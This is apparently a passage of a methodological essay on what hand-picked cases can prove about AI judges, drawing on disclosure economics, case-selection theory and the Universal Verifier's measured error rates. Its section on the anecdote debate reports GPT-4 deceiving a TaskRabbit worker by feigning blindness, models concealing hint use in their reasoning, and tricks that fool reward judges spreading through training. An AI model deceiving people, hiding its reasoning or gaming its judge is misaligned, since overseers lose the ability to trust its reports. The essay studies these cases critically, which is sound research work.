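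Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data, which is closer to the situation of a paper with room for three cases. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. If verdicts are either right or wrong and a paper prints three successes, a reader who reasons like this buyer assumes that the remaining 97 verdicts are no better than a success, which excludes nothing. This ideally sceptical reader therefore reaches the same result as the likelihood ratio gave. The economists' reply shows that hand-picked cases won't mislead such a reader, but it doesn't show that the reader learns anything from them.

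The same logic makes bad news very informative. If the author prints two successes and one failure, Milgrom's buyer concludes that the other 97 verdicts were also failures, since otherwise the author would have shown a third success. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found a related effect in a simple model of medical trials, in which a researcher knows something about where a treatment works and picks the trial site accordingly. An evaluator who approves unless the evidence is strongly negative can gain from the researcher's choice, because a bad result from a favourably chosen site is especially convincing, but an evaluator who approves only on strong positive evidence loses. Someone deciding whether to replace a working judge with a new one is probably closer to the second kind.

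But Milgrom's inference would be unfair if applied literally to AI papers. Cobbe and colleagues included three errors among their five cases, even though they had plenty of successes to print instead.

### How well people discount in practice

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of discounting on 414 students. Each round began with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, compared with 10% in a yellow urn; the rest carried B, C or D. A sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more when the receiver's estimate was higher.

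When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, the receivers' average guess was 82%, which is almost exactly right because the likelihood ratio is 45 to 10. When the sender could pick one ball out of 50, the average guess after an A fell to 64%. The students understood that a larger pool made the A weaker evidence. But a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if senders always show their best ball, an A is almost no evidence and the right guess is about 50%.

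The most serious argument for giving hand-picked cases some weight is that not all senders showed their best balls. Farina and colleagues identified a minority whom they call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held back and often showed their worst, against their own interest. They made up 17% of senders when senders could show three balls out of 50. Because of them, the evidence was more informative than the theory predicts.

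Researchers may well behave similarly. If 17% of them would refuse to print winning cases for a judge they knew to be worse, then seeing such cases has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.83, or about 1.2, in favor of the judge being better. This justifies a small update, but only because some researchers would be unwilling to mislead readers, so a plain recommendation from the same author would be about as informative.

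Even allowing for how senders actually behaved, the receivers were too trusting. In the game where senders showed one ball out of 50, the receivers' guesses after seeing a ball were on average ten percentage points higher than the best guess. When the sender had only one ball to show, their guesses were five points too high. The receivers made these errors even though they had good conditions for learning. They knew the size of the pool, played 30 rounds, and saw all of the sender's balls after each one, and the analysis covers only the last 15 rounds.

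Readers of papers don't get such feedback, and they often don't know how many cases the examples were picked from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a model in which an observer can't tell from the published data alone whether senders are leaving observations out. The observer also needs some prior idea of how much data the senders ought to have.

### When the best of many is better than a random one

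Selected evidence is sometimes more informative than the same amount of random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees n random measurements with one who sees the n highest out of k, knows k, and allows for the selection. For example, an examiner could set one question at random or let the candidate choose the best of several.

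In the simplest version, the evaluator sees one measurement, which equals the true quality plus random noise. The best of ten measurements is too high on average, but an evaluator who knows it is the best of ten also knows the size of that average error and can subtract it. The error that remains depends on how much the best of ten varies from one set of ten to the next.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten measurements is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59, so after subtracting 1.54 it is more precise than a measurement picked at random. If the noise instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail, the standard deviation is 1 for a single measurement and 1.24 for the best of ten, so the selected measurement is less precise.

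Di Tillio and colleagues prove a general condition for when a larger pool helps the evaluator. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. When a single measurement is shown, a larger pool always helps if the function −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards, and always hurts if that logarithm curves upwards. For the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm is a straight line, and a larger pool neither helps nor hurts because it only shifts the measurement by a known amount. Roughly speaking, selection helps when the upper tail of the noise is thinner than the Gumbel's. A second theorem gives a similar but stricter condition for showing several measurements.

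As the pool grows without limit, the single best measurement eventually reveals the true quality exactly if the noise is normal. The same holds for any noise with an unbounded hazard rate, which is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x.

A growing pool made the evidence worthless in the argument about judges but not here, because the results are measured on different scales. Normally distributed measurements have no maximum, so a good candidate's best result keeps exceeding a poor one's by the same margin on average. A verdict can be no better than right, and when the pool is large, a poor judge is almost as likely as a good one to give at least one right verdict. Farina and colleagues point out that the theorems assume continuous measurements and don't cover discrete ones. They prove the opposite result for signals with a finite number of possible values, all of which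 can occur whatever the truth is. If the sender shows the best of a fixed number of these signals, the information it provides falls to zero as that number increases.

Defenders of case studies could fairly argue that some correct verdicts are better evidence than others. Catching an error on the 43rd screenshot is more impressive than noticing a wrong total, and authors print their most impressive catches. Suppose a good judge catches 10% of a class of subtle errors and a poor judge catches 1%. If a judge catches one such error drawn at random, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the judge being good. If the author had 100 such errors to choose from, a poor judge would have caught at least one 63% of the time. The ratio would still be about 1.6, whereas an easy case picked from a pool that size would have no value as evidence. With 1,000 errors to choose from, the ratio falls to about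 1.

To judge reliability from a hand-picked case, a reader needs to know how often good and poor judges catch errors of that kind. Those rates have to be measured, because the case itself doesn't show them. Readers can't reliably estimate them from how hard the error is for a person to spot, since a model may easily find a number that a person would overlook.

The other condition is that the evaluator knows the size of the pool. With normal noise, the expected excess is 1.54 standard deviations for the best of 10 measurements, 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. A reader who doesn't know whether an author chose from 10 measurements or 1,000 could therefore overrate a result by 1.7 standard deviations. Di Tillio and colleagues write that a little uncertainty about the pool does little harm but a lot tends to hurt the evaluator, and they leave the general case as an open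 problem. They are less worried about selection on something only loosely related to what the reader sees, such as how readable a case is. Their result for a single measurement still holds in that situation under some further assumptions about the noise.

For judge papers this uncertainty is usually large, because authors often don't report the runs and prompts they dropped. An evaluator who ignores the selection altogether does worst. In the model, as the pool grows, that evaluator ends up approving every candidate and does no better than someone with no evidence.

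## What can a single case establish?

Hand-picked cases are poor evidence of how often a judge is right. But case studies have serious defenders, mostly in the social sciences, where the objection to them is decades old. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) rejects the common view that one cannot generalise from a single case.

One of his examples comes from physics. Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster, and this was refuted without a random sample of falling objects. Galileo imagined two objects of equal weight falling side by side, and then the same two stuck together. The joined object weighs twice as much, so on Aristotle's view it should fall faster than the two did separately, which is absurd. The air pump later let people drop a piece of lead and a feather in a vacuum, and they fell at the same speed.

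Flyvbjerg is right that Galileo could overturn Aristotle's law of falling objects with one experiment, but only because the law was about all objects. People who read about an AI judge usually want to know something other than whether a claim holds in every case.

### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What one sound case does |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | The judge can catch a wrong size in a shopping basket | Settles it |
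| A universal claim is false | It isn't true that the judge never accepts a failed order | Settles it |
| How a failure comes about | The judge accepted the order because it relied on the agent's summary | Suggests it |
| How often something happens | The judge accepts 5% of failed orders | Leaves it open |

A case is sound if the output and the verdict are real, the reference label is right, and the reader knows which version of the judge gave the verdict.

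The claims in the top two rows are closely related, because denying a universal claim means saying that an exception exists. Hand-picking a case doesn't weaken it as evidence for either claim. If someone searches a million verdicts for one failed order that the judge accepted, the acceptance is as real as if it had been the first verdict they read. But no number of caught errors can prove that a judge always catches them.

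Some papers make universal claims about judges. Rosset and colleagues say the key invariant of the Universal Verifier's design is that "no relevant screenshot evidence can go undetected". One trajectory in which their verifier overlooked a decisive screenshot would show that the system falls short of this. But most claims in judge papers are about rates, which a single counterexample doesn't refute. If developers report that their judge accepts 1% of bad outputs, a critic who publishes one accepted bad output confirms only that the rate isn't zero.

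Showing that a judge "can" do something also takes care, because the judge might have been lucky. A judge that tossed a coin would correctly reject half of all failed orders. Even a more detailed answer can be a fluke if the author has enough cases to choose from. A judge that picks one of 60 screenshots at random as the one that shows the error will be right once in 60 attempts on average, but an author with 100 such trajectories has an 81% chance of finding at least one lucky hit. Luck becomes less plausible as the correct output gets more specific, so the jacket order is more convincing, because judge A finds the right screenshot and also states what is wrong with it.

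### Typical, deviant and crucial cases

*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes seven ways to choose a case for a purpose. Its running example is the tendency of richer countries to be more democratic. A typical case is a country close to this trend, and a deviant case is one far from it, such as Singapore, which in the paper's 1995 data was much less democratic than its wealth would suggest.

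The trend might be that the WebVoyager judge rejects an order when a screenshot shows the wrong item. Such a rejection is a typical case, and a researcher would study it to see how the judge reached its verdict. The critique may cite the screenshot, or it may cite an unrelated problem, in which case the judge was right by accident.

A deviant case would be an order that the judge accepted although a screenshot showed the wrong item. The researcher looks for the cause of the mistake. By default, this judge receives only the last 30 screenshots of a long trajectory, so it would never see an error in the fifth of 60. If that is the cause, the judge should also miss other early errors in long trajectories, which the researcher can check on a larger set. According to Seawright and Gerring, a deviant case study usually begins with an anomaly and ends with a general proposition to test. They add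 that any deviant case will do if the aim is only to refute a claim that allows no exceptions.

Calling a case typical requires knowing the population it came from. Authors who introduce three successes as "typical examples" are claiming that their judge usually succeeds, and they need success rates to support that.

The crucial case is the most ambitious of these choices. Seawright and Gerring leave it out of their seven, but Gerring includes it in a list of nine. Flyvbjerg, who calls it a critical case, gives the example of a clinic that studied whether organic solvents damage workers' brains by choosing one workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the damage occurred even there, it probably occurred at careless workplaces too. This is a "least likely" case, where a positive finding suggests that the same holds almost everywhere. In a "most likely" case, the claim has its best chance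 of being true, so if it fails there, it probably fails elsewhere.

Rosset and colleagues report something close to a least likely case. An agent summarising a research paper reported an improvement of 6.2% on a measure of image captioning, but the paper's abstract gave 2.8%. The Universal Verifier caught the error, which Rosset and colleagues say even people would probably miss. This suggests, but does not prove, that the verifier would also catch a jacket in the wrong size. A most likely case would be a judge that accepts an order even though the agent wrote that it had given up. Missing such an obvious failure would cast doubt on the judge's ability to catch others.

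Arguments like these need a ranking of errors from easy to hard, and the ranking that seems natural to people may not hold for the judge. Flyvbjerg got such a ranking wrong in his own research. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in the country, so if planning gave way to power in Aalborg, it would probably do so everywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he realised that the local chamber of commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so the inference no longer held. Researchers who study judges could check their ranking by measuring the error rate for each kind of error, but then they wouldn't need the crucial case.

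A handful of cases drawn at random can easily misrepresent a population. Seawright and Gerring simulated 500 random samples of five cases each, measuring a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The sample means were right on average, but their standard deviation was 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of 1,000. Seawright and Gerring therefore prefer to choose cases deliberately when the sample is very small.

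*A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* is more favorable to random selection. In its simulations of studies that estimate causal effects, simple random sampling and "diverse" selection, which tries to cover the full range of variation, generally did better than most common methods. The five samples that Cobbe and colleagues printed are a diverse selection in this sense, because they cover all four outcomes of a verdict.

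### The dispute over anecdotes in AI safety

Researchers who study dangerous behaviour in AI have argued about the same question. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

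The most famous of those apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Stories like this convinced many people that apes could combine words into new meanings, although nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. (Washoe may simply have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both.)

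The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and analysed the signs statistically. After watching the videos for many hours, he concluded that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published his results, and funders withdrew from the field.

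Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research leans on anecdotes in much the same way. In a well-known example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples can be very informative, but they want researchers to report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

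Anecdotes are not enough even when the worry is about worst cases, because researchers need to know whether a behaviour recurs before they can interpret it or estimate the risk. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, for example, one call isn't enough to tell whether the player is cheating or misjudged the ball.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on four of the criticised papers, welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. He accepts that researchers need controls and repeatable measurements to make claims about how likely a behaviour is. But he thinks an anecdote is fine as an existence proof, provided nobody reads more into it, and that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the research.

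He considers controls critical when the question is how inclined a model is to misbehave, because it is trivially easy to make a model misbehave by telling it to. When the question is what a model is capable of, one demonstration can sometimes be enough, as long as the behaviour is too sophisticated to be a fluke. He thinks controls matter least in red-teaming, where researchers attack a safety process to find its failures, because the aim is to disprove a universal claim, such as that the model always follows its specification.

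The two sides are mostly discussing different rows of the table. One case can supply the existence proofs and counterexamples that Hubinger defends, but it can't establish the causes and frequencies that Summerfield and colleagues ask about. They disagree more about who is responsible when people exaggerate an anecdote in retelling it. Hubinger thinks researchers often can't foresee how the public will react, which is fair, but it is also a good reason to print a frequency beside the anecdote.

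Most of this applies to AI judges too, and Terrace's remedy takes much less work for them. He had to film a chimpanzee and study the recordings, whereas developers who run a judge on 1,000 trajectories already have all 1,000 verdicts. Getting labels to compare the verdicts with takes more work.

Judges can also respond to cues that a reader doesn't see. In early versions of the Universal Verifier, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it. Rosset and colleagues found that the resulting criteria were lenient or matched what the agent had done instead of what the task required. They now have the model write the rubric before it sees the trajectory. A case printed from an early version could have looked thorough, with a detailed list of criteria and a tick beside each one.

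Hubinger's point about red-teaming is especially strong for judges that supply rewards in training. Such training amplifies whatever the judge accepts, so a trick that fools the judge can become common even if it was very rare at the start. A critic who shows that such a trick works repeatedly has found something important, even without knowing how often it occurs in ordinary outputs.

### Phantom criteria

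Single cases are very useful to developers before they publish anything. Rosset and colleagues found one of their verifier's main faults while reading logs of agents' trajectories. The verifier has a model write a rubric for each task, and these rubrics often included "phantom criteria", demands the user had never made.

In one task, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then songs by any of the performers on Spotify. The agent earned 5 of the 9 points on the old rubric, or 56%, and the verifier marked the trajectory as a failure. Three of the 9 points were for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had asked for. The improved rubric left out these three criteria, so the agent's score rose to 5 out of 6, or 83%. That is above the 80% that Rosset and colleagues use as a pass mark when they compare such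 scores with human judgments.

Few causal explanations from a single case are as well supported as this one, because readers can check it by crossing out the three lines and redoing the sum.

In another of their examples, the agent had to find a well-rated hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop. It scored 2 out of 8 under the old rubric. Two phantom criteria accounted for 4 of the lost points, but removing them leaves 2 out of 4, which is still a failure. Under the new rubric, the agent scored 9 out of 9, largely because it got full marks for finding the hotel, where it previously got none. So something besides phantom criteria must have changed this verdict.

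Rosset and colleagues print three such examples, and in each one the old rubric failed a successful trajectory that the new one passed. These examples can't show whether the new rubrics also pass more bad work, which they might, since a shorter rubric gives an agent fewer ways to lose points. To find out, someone has to run the verifier on bad trajectories as well as good ones. Rosset and colleagues did this with human labels, and the redesigned verifier agreed with people more closely than two older verifiers did.

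However, that test covers the whole redesign. The paper attributes roughly half of the improvement in Cohen's kappa during development to better rubrics, but it calls this an anecdotal observation, and the estimate includes several other changes to the rubrics. Nobody has measured the effect of the phantom criteria alone.

A single case can also suggest a much broader rule. The verifier marked one trajectory as failed because the agent inferred, without evidence, that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. It marked another as failed because the agent didn't distinguish an apartment from a rental unit. From cases like these, the human expert on the project concluded that the verifier should separate nitpicks from critical failures. Rules of this kind led to large jumps in agreement with the human labels.

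Rosset and colleagues also set an AI agent to improve the verifier, and it mostly patched individual failures. Starting from the expert's best version, it made ten attempts and reversed six because the false positive rate rose or kappa fell, though it later retried one of those six changes and accepted it. Each patch had a sensible purpose, such as matching the verifier's examples more closely, and reading the failures alone wouldn't have shown which patches would help.

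### When cases suggest the wrong cause

A set of cases can point to the wrong cause even if every case in it is sound. Several studies have found that language models acting as judges favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference or narcissism. A case study might show a judge voting for its own wrong answer to a maths problem over another model's correct one. After three such cases, most readers would conclude that the judge is biased towards itself, though its votes could have another cause.

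*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation. The evidence comes from questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be bad at marking other answers to it, so it might have voted for the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's own bad answer with a bad answer from another model. They then subtracted the probability that the judge voted for the other model's bad answer from the probability that it voted for its own, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

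They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 9 datasets. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%. The probability it gave other models' wrong answers differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Without that comparison, the 35.5% would look like a substantial bias.

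Some models do favour themselves. On the same test, the larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Without the control, both models would have looked biased, and the printed cases could have looked identical.

The control isn't perfect, since two bad answers can be bad in different ways. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and when they used only models of similar ability. For the more subjective tasks, other language models decided which answer was better. The judges they tested are also much less capable than the best current models, so the 10.4% figure may not hold for newer judges.

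More cases of the original kind would never have revealed the problem, because they all show a judge voting for itself and none show how that judge treats someone else's mistakes. The Nashville example includes a control, in a sense, because a reader can remove the suspected cause and see the verdict change.

Printing the judge's explanation doesn't establish why it reached its verdict. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models switched their answers to match a hint but often didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. A critique that cites a screenshot is useful evidence about why the judge rejected the order, but it could leave out whatever decided the verdict.

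### Why readers infer rates anyway

Hand-picked cases would do little harm if readers took them only as proof that something can happen. In 1980, the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested whether people draw broader conclusions from a single case. They gave participants a story about a woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, a web page about the experiment, they told one group that she was typical of people on welfare, told another that she was atypical, and told a third nothing about how typical she was.

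A textbook summary, Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, describes the story as a vivid account of a woman who abused the welfare system. The story made people's attitudes towards welfare less positive, whether the researchers had called her typical or atypical.

If readers of AI papers react the same way, the "cherry-picked" label that Cobbe and colleagues put on their examples protects readers less than one would hope. The effect may well be weaker for AI judges, since welfare is a more emotive subject. The students Farina and colleagues tested did discount selected evidence, but they knew the size of the pool it came from.

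Training in research doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl studied a related mistake, in which an experimenter uses too few examples to represent a category. For instance, an experimenter might compare reactions to men and women by showing participants one man and one woman. Wells and Windschitl collected responses from 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology faculty members. All three groups tended to overlook the need for more examples unless the problem was rather obvious.

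Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one AI answer to another. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

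In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates at all. So people don't treat every correct answer as a sign of general ability. Vafa and colleagues then concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, using a small language model trained on earlier responses to find them. This worked, which means that people generalise in fairly consistent ways. (It also means that the full dataset can't show how often people generalise from an arbitrary answer.)

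A model that answers one question correctly may fail another that people consider related. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and use the first model only for arithmetic. The first model then answers every question it receives correctly, while the second gets a third of its questions wrong if the three subjects come up equally often.

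Real models showed signs of this. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, they could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident.

The participants predicted how well unnamed models would answer questions, and the models that Vafa and colleagues evaluated are now old. If people generalise about judges in a similar way, a printed case will most persuade readers whose own task resembles it. A clothing shop owner might see the jacket order and expect judge A to notice a wrong colour, quantity or delivery address. Judge A may be good at all of these, but the owner has only seen it check a size.

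## What does a full comparison show that cases leave out?

The shop owner would learn far more about judge A from a labelled test than from one wrong size it caught. Rosset and colleagues published a few side-by-side cases for the Universal Verifier and a test on 246 labelled trajectories, and the two give quite different impressions of it.

### Three verifiers and two sets of trajectories

The test compares the Universal Verifier with two older verifiers. The WebVoyager judge runs on GPT-4o and gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer in one prompt, but no list of the agent's actions. WebJudge runs on o4-mini. It extracts the key points of the task, scores each screenshot for relevance, and bases its verdict on the most relevant ones and the full list of actions. It isn't given the final answer, which may contain false claims. The Universal Verifier runs on the newer GPT-5.2. It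 uses the actions and the final answer, and picks the most relevant screenshots separately for each item of its rubric. This takes a lot of computing, with 65 model calls for a typical trajectory of 47 screenshots.

The labelled trajectories, which the paper calls CUAVerifierBench, are 246 runs by the same small web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, on tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark. Annotators hired through another company labelled the other 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per trajectory. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a separate process label records whether the agent worked well, even if something like a login wall stopped it. The figures below are for outcomes unless otherwise noted.

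### The cases

The paper calls its three examples of old and improved rubrics "representative". Two are the Nashville concert and the Jakarta hotel. In the third, a user wanted LinkedIn listings for computer vision research jobs in Seattle and the latest free Stanford course on the subject. The agent scored 4 out of 12 under the old rubric, partly because its answer lacked details the user hadn't requested, such as the course's syllabus. It scored 8 out of 8 under the new one.

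Someone who read only these three corrected rejections would think that the old verifier was too harsh and that its designers had fixed the problem. WebVoyager and WebJudge don't appear in the cases.

The paper also includes errors that the Universal Verifier caught. One agent, for example, put a coolant sensor in the shopping basket when the user had only asked it to compare delivery options. These cases rightly make the verifier look observant. Neither kind of case shows the finished verifier rejecting a successful trajectory, though it rejects nearly a third of them.

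### What the labels add

The table gives both error rates for each verifier, including versions of the older two that run on GPT-5.2.

| Verifier and model | Bad accepted, internal set | Good rejected, internal set | Bad accepted, outside set | Good rejected, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
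| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The paper's abstract reports that the false positive rate fell to "near zero" but doesn't mention the false negative rate. On both sets, the Universal Verifier accepts far less bad work than the original WebVoyager judge but rejects more good work. Compared with the original WebJudge, it rejects more good work only on the outside set.

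The trade-off between the two kinds of error is easier to judge from counts. A verifier's accuracy and its two error rates determine the share of good trajectories, g. On the internal set, the Universal Verifier is 81% accurate, accepting 68% of good trajectories and rejecting 99% of bad ones. So 0.68g + 0.99(1 − g) = 0.81, which makes g about 0.58, or 81 good trajectories and 59 bad ones. The same method gives about 17 good and 89 bad on the outside set.

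On the internal set, WebVoyager with GPT-4o accepted about 27 bad trajectories and rejected about 19 good ones, while the Universal Verifier accepted about 1 bad trajectory and rejected about 26 good ones. Switching to the Universal Verifier therefore removes about 26 false positives and adds about 7 false negatives. On the outside set, it removes about 46 false positives and adds about 3 false negatives.

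Most people would accept either trade-off, but it gets worse as agents improve, because there is less bad work to catch and more good work to reject. At the internal set's error rates, the two verifiers would make equally many mistakes if about 85% of trajectories were good. If 95% were good, WebVoyager would make about 250 mistakes per 1,000 trajectories and the Universal Verifier about 305. The Universal Verifier could still be the better choice if accepting bad work does much more harm than rejecting good work.

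Even when a verifier's false positive rate is near zero, much of what it accepts can be bad. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier accepted only 8% of the bad trajectories, but there were five times as many bad ones as good ones. It accepted about 12 good trajectories and 7 bad ones, so more than a third of what it accepted was bad.

### How certain are these rates?

Some of the percentages are based on very few trajectories. The next table gives approximate counts and, in brackets, 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

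| Error | Universal Verifier | WebVoyager, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bad accepted, internal set | 1 of 59 (0–9%) | 27 of 59 (34–58%) |
| Good rejected, internal set | 26 of 81 (23–43%) | 19 of 81 (16–34%) |
| Bad accepted, outside set | 7 of 89 (4–15%) | 53 of 89 (49–69%) |
| Good rejected, outside set | 5 of 17 (13–53%) | 2 of 17 (3–34%) |

The drop in false positives is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in false negatives is much less certain, and on the outside set it is a difference of only three trajectories. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two verifiers are equally good here, since both judged the same trajectories. A sharper test would count the good trajectories that only one verifier rejected, but that count can't be worked out from the published rates.

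The paper's own margins are much narrower. It reports a false positive rate of 0.01 plus or minus 0.01 for the Universal Verifier on the internal set. But those margins show only how much the result varied when Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier three times on the same trajectories. They don't account for which 59 failures happened to be in the set. A different 59 could easily include several that the verifier would accept.

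### What the newer model did

The comparison so far mixes two changes, because the Universal Verifier has both a new design and a newer model. Rosset and colleagues therefore gave the older verifiers GPT-5.2 as well. In all four comparisons, the false positive rate fell and the false negative rate rose. On the internal set, the WebVoyager judge went from lenient to harsh, and WebJudge's false negative rate rose from 33% to 57% while its accuracy fell from 72% to 64%.

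They also tried the reverse and ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o. On the internal set it then accepted 36% of the bad trajectories and rejected 12% of the good ones. This completes a small grid of two designs and two models:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% bad accepted, 24% good rejected | 10% bad accepted, 44% good rejected |
| Universal Verifier | 36% bad accepted, 12% good rejected | 1% bad accepted, 32% good rejected |

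On this set, with either design, the newer model lowers the false positive rate by 35 percentage points but raises the false negative rate by 20. The new design lowers both rates with either model, the false positive rate by 9 points and the false negative rate by 12.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the verifier's architecture rather than its model. That is reasonable for kappa, since WebVoyager's rose only from 0.31 to 0.43 with GPT-5.2, compared with 0.64 for the Universal Verifier. But architecture doesn't explain most of the fall in false positives reported in the abstract, from 45% to 1%. The model accounts for 35 of those 44 points.

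GPT-5.2 also makes the Universal Verifier unusually strict. With GPT-5, the verifier accepted 5% of the bad trajectories and rejected 21% of the good ones, and its kappa was higher than with GPT-5.2. A developer who worries about losing good work might well prefer that version.

The outside set has no figures for the new design on GPT-4o. When both judges used GPT-5.2 on that set, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the bad trajectories, compared with 28% for WebVoyager, but it rejected about 5 of the 17 good ones, compared with 3 for WebVoyager. So the only evidence that the design reduces both errors comes from the set its designers used to develop it.

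A more elaborate design doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adapted WebJudge to phone apps and compared it with a simple judge on 931 trajectories, using GPT-5-mini for both. The simple judge was 90.8% accurate and WebJudge 87.6%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.9 to 5.4 points. WebJudge also used 20 times as many tokens. It had higher precision (the share of accepted trajectories that really are good), at 92.2% to 88.3%, but was less accurate overall because it rejected more good trajectories.

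### Why the internal set is weaker evidence

The Universal Verifier's main designer ran 32 experiments in three weeks and checked the results against the labels of the internal set's 140 trajectories. Some of the changes that survived will have suited those trajectories in particular. Even when the prompts stayed the same, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 from one test to another, so a version can look like an improvement by chance. The designer's work ended at a kappa of about 0.7, but the average over three runs in the final comparison is 0.64.

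The in-house annotators also followed the guidelines that shaped the verifier. If those guidelines are too lenient on some mistake or too strict on another, the labels and the verifier's verdicts will still match.

The older verifiers also scored higher in earlier tests. The WebVoyager judge, using a different version of GPT-4, agreed with people 85% of the time, and WebJudge 86%. On the two sets here, the WebVoyager judge agreed with people 67% and 48% of the time, and WebJudge 72% and 64%. The agents and tasks were different, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much a verifier gains from being tested on its own development set, but it is a good reason to discount figures from such sets.

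The Universal Verifier still performed well on the outside set. Its kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and its false positive rate rose from 1% to 8%, though that rise could be chance with numbers this small. On process labels, the false positive rate rose from 4% to 20%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The outside set deserves more weight because its tasks come from another benchmark and the development experiments ran on the internal set. It isn't fully independent, though, because annotators settled on its labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's false negative rate was 62%. Browserbase, the company that managed the annotators, also employs one of the paper's authors and now offers an evaluator based on the Universal Verifier.

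Both sets are also limited to a single agent, and the error rates don't seem to carry over to others. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on 593 trajectories in which GPT-5 attempted the WebVoyager tasks, and it accepted 71% of them. A verifier that accepts 68% of good work and 1% of bad work can accept at most 68% of any set of trajectories. So on GPT-5's work, the Universal Verifier's false negative rate must be lower than the 32% measured on the internal set, unless it also accepts more failures.

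This affects the paper's claim that the rival WebVoyager judge accepted 72% of GPT-5's failures. Nobody had labelled the 593 trajectories by hand, so the paper treats the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. Some of the trajectories it rejected were probably successes. If the Universal Verifier rejects 23% of successes, the low end of the interval above, GPT-5's true success rate would be about 92%, close to the WebVoyager judge's figure of 91%.

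### A larger test

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges on more varied material in *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from four agents on tasks from five benchmarks, though Rosset and colleagues later disputed some of the labels. The *AgentRewardBench* team held out 1,106 of the trajectories and tested 12 judges on them.

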